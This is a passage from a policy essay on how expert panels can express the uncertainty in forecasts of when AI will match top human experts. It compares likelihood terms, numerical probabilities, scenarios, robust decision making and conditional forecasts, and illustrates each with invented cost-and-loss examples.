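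The evidence is probably "limited", because nobody has observed AI overtake experts in every field and forecasters have to extrapolate from narrower abilities. The best recent measurements concern AI research at one company, and they surprised the makers of the most detailed model. There is more evidence about software and mathematics, but forecasters can infer little from it about other fields.

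Agreement is clearly "low", since even Kokotajlo and Lifland give dates years apart, and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an easier milestone a later date than either of theirs.

With those two ratings, none of the likelihood terms in the table would be allowed. If the evidence has improved enough in 2026 to count as "medium", as someone might argue, a confidence rating would be possible, but so much disagreement would make it a low one. The rules for giving the probability of an event call for high confidence, so a strict author team would still leave the terms out.

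The IPCC's conditions would be easier to meet for a narrower milestone, such as the first AI to succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person a full working day. METR has tracked this precisely defined measure for years, so forecasters would have less to disagree about. Narrow milestones are also the ones for which Bengio and colleagues gave numbers. But the FrontierMath forecasts also concerned a narrow milestone and still missed badly, so meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a good forecast.

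For the broader milestone, following the IPCC's rules strictly would deprive ministers of numbers they could use. A panel can instead report the estimates as other people's opinions. For example, it can check that Kokotajlo gives a probability above 50%, and print this without committing itself to the number. These reports can still mislead if the panel quotes only forecasters it agrees with, so it should decide in advance whose estimates to include. The panel can also follow the IPCC's treatment of sea level and publish a wide, low-confidence range without a likelihood term.

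### A model statement

A statement for ministers that combined these two approaches could read as follows, using figures available in early December 2026.

Estimates of the chance that AI will match or exceed top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2029 range from under 20% to over 50%. Confidence in any single figure is low because the evidence is limited and experts disagree. Forecasters who give the highest figures expect AI to keep speeding up AI research, as it appears to be doing at one leading company, and assume that nobody deliberately slows it down. Sceptics argue that AI would still need data from other fields, which may be slow to collect. In spring 2026, the median expert on one panel gave an easier milestone only about a 20% chance of being reached by 2039. The higher estimates should fall if progress at AI companies returns to its earlier pace during 2027.

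The first sentence contains the milestone, the date and both ends of the range. If a journalist or a language model keeps only that sentence, readers will still learn that estimates differ widely. They will lose the reasons and the assumption about a slowdown, but a sentence that included those too would be too long to quote.

The upper figure is Kokotajlo's, as Patel reported it in November. Erdil's estimate for the same event was about 20%. "Under 20%" is inferred from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel. If its median expert gives an easier milestone a 20% chance by 2039, the harder one must have a lower chance before 2029. The panel answered before METR's November findings, so a careful author would check whether its members had changed their minds before reusing the figure.

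The statement has no likelihood term because no single term fits a range from under 20% to over 50%, which spans parts of "unlikely", "about as likely as not" and "more likely than not". A strict reading of the grid wouldn't give "low confidence", but most ministers won't know the grid, and the same sentence explains the rating.

The sceptics' argument comes right after the case for the higher figures, so that ministers don't have to search an annex for it. An accompanying table would ideally name the forecasters, because a minister may want to question them. The final sentence describes evidence that should change the estimate, which would help a government decide when to ask for a new one.

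A panel would need similar sentences for later dates, perhaps 2035 and 2045, because governments plan schools and power stations more than two years ahead. If the UN panel repeated these sentences in May 2027 with new numbers, readers could see whether the estimates had risen or fallen and whether the forecasters agreed more closely.

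## What each form of statement does to a decision

Even a careful statement about AI arrival dates helps a minister decide what to do only if it separates cases where the minister should act from cases where they shouldn't.

### A measure that costs 10

Suppose, with invented figures in billions, that a measure costs 10 and prevents a loss of 100 if a milestone arrives before 2029. If the milestone arrives later, the government has wasted its money. Let p be the probability of arrival before 2029. A government without the measure loses 100p on average, so the measure pays when

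100p > 10, or p > 10%.

In general, the threshold is the cost of the measure divided by the loss it prevents.

| What the minister hears about arrival before 2029 | Average loss without the measure | Buy at a cost of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| "28%" | 28 | Yes |
| "Very unlikely" (0–10%) | 0 to 10 | No |
| "Unlikely" (0–33%) | 0 to 33 | Unclear |
| "Between 5 and 40%" | 5 to 40 | Unclear without a further rule |
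| "2030", meant as a median | 0 to 50 | Unclear |
| Four scenarios, one with arrival before 2029 | 0 to 100 | Unclear |

A statement settles the choice if its whole range lies on one side of the threshold. "Unlikely" doesn't settle this one, but it would be precise enough for a measure that cost 40, because the average loss can't exceed 33. "Very unlikely" would be too vague for a measure that cost 2. Even rounding that loses little accuracy matters to a reader whose threshold falls inside a term's range. A panel can't know the price of every measure its readers are considering, which is a good practical reason to print a number.

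Stephen Schneider, who co-wrote the IPCC's first uncertainty guidance, made a similar point about warming in *The worst-case scenario*. He noted that a "likely" range can leave a 5 to 17% chance of something worse than its upper end, and that people buy insurance against smaller risks. For AI, the neglected danger is usually early arrival. If a panel gave 2029 to 2050 as its likely range, as much as 34% of the probability could lie outside it. If half of that, 17%, fell before 2029, the measure would be worth buying.

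A single year can mislead in either direction. Suppose the forecaster gives a 28% chance of arrival before 2029, with 2030 as the median and 2028 as the most probable year. A minister who is told "2030" and takes it literally will skip the measure, which saves 10 but leaves an average loss of 28. If told "2028" instead, the minister will buy the measure, but might pay as much as 60 for it, more than the average loss.

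With a range of 5 to 40%, the minister needs a rule for deciding. A minister who considers only the worst case compares an expected loss of 40 with the cost of buying, which is 10, and buys. A minister who wants to limit regret also buys, because buying could waste 5 on average (if the chance is 5%), while going without could cost an extra 30 (if it is 40%). The rules disagree if the range is 5 to 12%. The worst case still favours buying, but limiting regret favours going without, which could cost only an extra 2, while buying could still waste 5. Under the rule that Bradley and colleagues recommend, a minister with more at stake would also start from a wider range.

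The model statement for ministers gave a range from "under 20%" to "over 50%" for AI that matches top experts before 2029. "Under 20%" could mean 15%, which would justify the measure, or 2%, which would not. A panel should therefore ask its most sceptical members for a specific figure.

When scenarios come without probabilities, like the OECD's four for 2030, the minister has to assign them. If the milestone arrives before 2029 in one of four scenarios, and the minister treats all four as equally probable, the chance is 25% and the measure is worth buying. If the writers had described eleven later arrivals instead of three, equal weighting would give about 8%, and the minister wouldn't buy. The decision would change without any new evidence about AI. The minister could more easily judge whether the early scenario deserves more than 10%. Many people who can't choose between 20% and 50% could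 answer that.

Real measures are more complicated than this one. If the measure prevented only a quarter of the loss, the threshold would rise to 40%. If it took three years to build, a government that started now would finish too late for any arrival before 2029, and would need probabilities for later years instead.

### Separating ignorance from chance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes that experts report more than one number, because a single probability mixes chance with ignorance. Lohn imagines a six-sided die with only three sides visible, one with a star and two blank. Judging from the visible sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. Lohn's "belief" counts only the star that is certain to be there, so it is 1/6. "Plausibility" also counts the three hidden sides, since each could have a star, so it is 4/6.

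Suppose a star would cause a loss of 100. A measure that costs 10 is worth buying whether the chance of a star is 17%, 33% or 67%. A measure that costs 25 is worth buying at 33% or 67% but not at 17%, so the decision depends on the hidden sides. If there is time, the minister should look at another side before paying.

Lohn also shows that experts who give the same probability can differ greatly in how much they claim to know. One expert who gives a 25% chance of catastrophe may be 25% certain that it will happen and 75% certain that it won't. Another who gives 25% may be 0.1% certain that it will, 0.3% certain that it won't, and ignorant about the remaining 99.6%. Stating that ignorance is more candid but hardly helps with a purchase decision, because belief is then 0.1%, plausibility is 99.7%, and almost every threshold for buying lies between them.

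### Testing plans instead of predicting dates

*Characterizing Climate-Change Uncertainties for Decision-Makers* (Lempert, Nakicenovic and colleagues, 2004) calls the usual approach "predict-then-act", in which analysts settle the probabilities and then rank policies by their expected results. This often works well for narrow problems. Under deep uncertainty, though, experts' probabilities may describe the world badly, and decision-makers tend to believe the experts whose figures suit their priorities.

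Robust decision making reverses the order, so analysts start with the policies on offer and look for one that does reasonably well compared with the others across many plausible futures. The losses in this invented example include the cost of each plan.

| Plan | Arrival in 2028, after a warning | Arrival in 2028, without warning | Arrival in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency programme, starting now | 30 | 30 | 60 |
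| Ten-year training programme | 110 | 110 | 10 |
| Training programme plus a small emergency team | 45 | 75 | 15 |

The analysts begin with the emergency programme and the training programme, and test each in every future. In a real study, a computer would generate many cases, each pairing a guess about how the world works with a plan. The analysts then sort the cases to find where each plan fails. Here, the emergency programme is expensive if the milestone takes until 2040, and the training programme isn't ready by 2028.

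Next they hedge cheaply by adding a small emergency team to the training programme, with a trigger for expanding it, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. Across the three futures, the combined plan's largest shortfall against the best plan is 45, compared with 50 for the emergency programme and 80 for training alone, although it isn't the best choice in any of them. Its remaining weakness is that AI could arrive in 2028 without warning.

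Probabilities enter only at the end. Let a be the probability of arrival in 2028 without warning, and b the probability of arrival in 2028 after a warning. The emergency programme has a lower expected loss than the combined plan only if

6a + 4b > 3,

and training alone does better than the combined plan only if

8a + 14b < 1.

The combined plan is best if the total chance of arrival in 2028 is between 12.5% and 50%, however that chance divides between the two cases. A forecaster who put the total at 15% could therefore recommend the same plan as one who put it at 45%. A forecaster who put it at 5% should recommend training alone, and one who put it at 80% should recommend the emergency programme.

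Lempert and colleagues describe a 2002 study of how fast to cut emissions in the near term. The choice of strategy depended on the probabilities of severe climate damage and highly variable weather, but hardly at all on the other uncertainties considered, so experts could concentrate on those two probabilities.

The method still relies on judgment, because analysts choose the futures and the plans. A plan may look robust only because nobody thought of the future in which it fails. Lempert and colleagues concede this and think prediction is probably more useful where science can set firm limits on the problem or where there are few ways to hedge.

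Triggers are another weakness. Sarma and colleagues suggest some, such as AI automating more than half of AI research, but warn against treating them as automatic trip wires. AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests designed to stay difficult for years, but no single milestone dramatically changed policy. A government that adopted the combined plan and then ignored its trigger would lose 75 instead of 45.

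### The case against probabilities

Some critics think governments shouldn't use such probabilities at all. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), makes this case about the risk that AI will cause human extinction. Their argument is partly political. A government that restricts people's freedom owes them a justification, so it must be able to explain where a forecaster's number came from.

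It is doubtful that anyone can justify a numerical estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can count past car accidents, but nothing like this has happened before. Scientists can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and records of thousands of small impacts, but AI has no comparable theory. Forecasters therefore have to rely on their own judgment, which varies widely. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median estimate of the chance of extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade one another.

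A good record on other questions doesn't solve this, because scoring rules barely penalise people who exaggerate tiny risks. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. They calculate that it would take around a trillion forecasts to show reliably, using the Brier score, that the first is better. Yet the difference between a 0.01% risk and a 1% risk could decide whether a government tries to stop AI development.

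This part of the argument mostly fails for arrival dates, because the disputed probabilities are much larger. On twenty independent questions about events that each have a true probability of 5%, a forecaster who always answered 5% would have about a 98% chance of beating one who always answered 28%. Independent questions about AI are scarce, but twenty are far easier to find than a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that success in forecasting AI milestones is evidence of skill at forecasting later ones. They also think forecasts need less justification when a government is only preparing for economic disruption than when it is restricting AI.

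Their demand for an explanation does apply to dates. They say that policymakers should ignore surveys that merely add up researchers' opinions, and they criticise the AI Impacts survey, the series that produced the dates of 2047 and 2116. Ignoring such surveys seems too harsh, since they can still show a minister how widely researchers disagree. But a panel should not base a date on a survey alone.

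They also object to the milestones. When they wrote, Metaculus gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040. They agreed with the forecast, but the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which they thought too weak a test to matter for policy. Their later essay *AGI is not a milestone* argues that a company's announcement of AGI, by whatever definition, would not be an event anyone needed to act on, because AI's effects on the world don't change abruptly when it crosses such a threshold.

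If they are right, the loss of 100 in the invented example would not follow directly from the milestone, and the minister might have years after the milestone to buy the measure. This is plausible for jobs. Sarma and colleagues also think labour policy can respond to effects that governments observe, provided they have already built systems for retraining and unemployment insurance. It is much less plausible for security, because an AI model that can help someone design a dangerous pathogen is a threat as soon as it exists, even if nobody sells it.

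Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. They expect restrictions on AI development to increase the risk and want governments to reject them. A reader of their essay replied that we can't be confident restrictions would make the risk worse if nobody can estimate it, and that a good policy should also work if the risk is high. The reader is right, so distrust of the numbers supports plans that work in many futures, including the dangerous ones.

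Sarma and colleagues make a milder case, advising governments to treat forecasts as scenarios, much as defence planners prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. Planners should look for scenarios that are plausible, would have serious consequences, and have received too little preparation. This works well when preparation costs little. A written plan that costs 1 and prevents a loss of 100 is worth having at any probability above 1%. A new agency that costs 40 and prevents the same loss needs a probability above 40%, so a minister can't justify it just by calling the scenario "plausible".

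### The dispute over emissions scenarios

Climate scientists have argued about whether to attach probabilities to projections since 2000, when the IPCC published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and said that nobody could assign a likelihood to any of them. The IPCC's next assessment projected warming of 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100 without indicating which part of the range was most probable.

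Schneider objected that if experts don't assign probabilities, decision-makers inevitably will, without the techniques that experts use to control bias (as summarised in the IPCC's *Fourth Assessment Report*, 2007). Grubler and Nakicenovic took the scenario authors' side in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* (2001), arguing that scientists should research all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur".

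That same year, Wigley and Raper supplied the missing probabilities in *Interpretation of High Projections for Global-Mean Warming*. Assuming that every emissions scenario was equally likely, they concluded that warming near either end of the IPCC's range was very improbable. The IPCC later repeated their warning that the results were only as realistic as the assumptions behind them. Wigley and Raper stated their assumption, but an official who picks the middle of a range makes a similar one, probably without noticing.

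The scenario authors refused to assign probabilities because future emissions depend on politics, technology and economic growth, which influence one another and may not follow past patterns. Lempert and colleagues, who included Nakicenovic, add that people tend to treat any published probability distribution as a fact about the future, even when it only summarises a set of assumptions.

In 2020 Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters recommended a single set of best-estimate probabilities for emissions scenarios. Critics replied that this could give decision-makers a false sense of certainty. More recently, the IPCC responded to press coverage of its highest-emissions scenario by explaining that the scenario was the most extreme of five illustrative ones and that the Seventh Assessment would consider newer work.

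Schneider had the better argument about how people read a range, but the scenario authors were right to be wary of assigning probabilities to policies. A government doesn't need a panel to estimate how likely its own decisions are. An AI panel could therefore give probabilities for how fast AI will advance under each policy, without estimating how likely each policy is.

### Dates that depend on policy

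Suppose that a milestone has a 50% chance of arriving before 2029 if nobody slows AI down, and a 15% chance if governments do. A forecaster who thinks that a slowdown has a 60% chance would report an overall probability of

0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 15% = 29%.

A minister might read "29%" and decide that no slowdown is necessary. If other governments reason the same way, the correct figure is 50%. Another reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay illustrated the same mistake with an asteroid. If people expect to deflect it, the chance of an impact is close to zero, but they can't use that as a reason not to deflect it.

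The minister needs the two conditional figures, 50% and 15%. Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional forecasts because decision-makers have underused forecasts, partly because a probability alone doesn't show how a decision would affect the outcome.

Conditional forecasts can mislead too, because governments are more likely to slow AI down when it is advancing quickly.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress |
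|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments slow AI down | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of arrival before 2029 without a slowdown | 80% | 10% |
| Chance of arrival before 2029 with a slowdown | 50% | 5% |

In futures with a slowdown, the chance of arrival is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%. In futures without one, it is 0.2 × 80% + 0.8 × 10% = 24%. The slowdown reduces the chance under both fast and slow progress, but comparing these totals makes it seem to increase the chance. The minister needs the figures that would apply if governments made the decision without regard to the pace of AI, which are 27.5% with a slowdown and 45% without one. A panel should therefore ask what would happen if governments adopted a named measure on a named date, whatever the state of AI at the time.

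Forecasts can also change the outcome they describe. Sarma and colleagues note that early dates may attract money and talent, which could speed AI up, but may also make regulation seem urgent. Late dates may reduce investment or cause complacency. Their best example is Moore's law, which began as an observation about computer chips and became a target. The US semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for its technology roadmaps, and Gordon Moore called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy" because companies believed they had to keep up with the curve or fall behind.

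A forecast can also make itself wrong. If an early AI date persuades governments to slow development and the milestone then comes late, the forecaster may look wrong even though the warning worked. Stating the condition, such as "if nobody deliberately slows AI down", protects the forecaster from unfair blame. It also gives forecasters an excuse for being wrong, because people can argue afterwards about whether a slowdown took place. A panel should define in advance what would count as a slowdown.

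### Spreading preparations across the dates

Ord recommends that governments, academics and civil society hedge against an early arrival, because people will be least prepared then. He suggests putting somewhat more effort into this than the probability of an early arrival alone would justify. He suspects that people who already work on AI safety may have gone too far, and may be betting on an early arrival instead of hedging against one.

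A late arrival would leave time for work that takes years to produce results, such as training students or founding a field of research. When Ord first met Allan Dafoe ten years ago, Dafoe was trying to start the field of AI governance, and Ord didn't know what the phrase meant. The field now has hundreds of practitioners. Plans for a late arrival should also depend less on current circumstances, since by 2035 different companies may lead in AI and different politicians will probably be in power.

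Google DeepMind's 2025 paper on technical AGI safety treats powerful AI by 2030 as plausible. Because timelines are uncertain, it proposes an "anytime" approach, in which the company should be able to introduce safety measures at short notice. It therefore concentrates on measures that engineers can add to the way they already build models. This is a sensible hedge for one company, but if everyone did the same, nobody would do the slower research that Ord values.

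Sarma and colleagues separate government investments that make sense whatever the arrival date, such as technical expertise and the ability to test AI systems, from those that depend on the date, such as strict near-term safety requirements. They warn that the danger of being unprepared can be used to justify almost any amount of spending. Premature regulation also does harm, including by creating rules that only large companies can afford to follow and by deterring people from starting research. These harms are hard to see, but ignoring them makes the threshold for action look lower than it is.

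There is little direct evidence that better forecasts lead governments to better decisions about AI. Sarma and colleagues say that officials underuse forecasts, but they did not measure this. The experiments with national security officials tested their support for invented operations, and Moore's law shows only that a forecast can coordinate an industry. Researchers could test the question more directly by giving budget officials the same AI forecast expressed as a year, a likelihood term, a percentage or a set of scenarios. Each official would divide a fixed sum among measures with different costs and completion dates, and the researchers could see which form led to the smallest expected losses.
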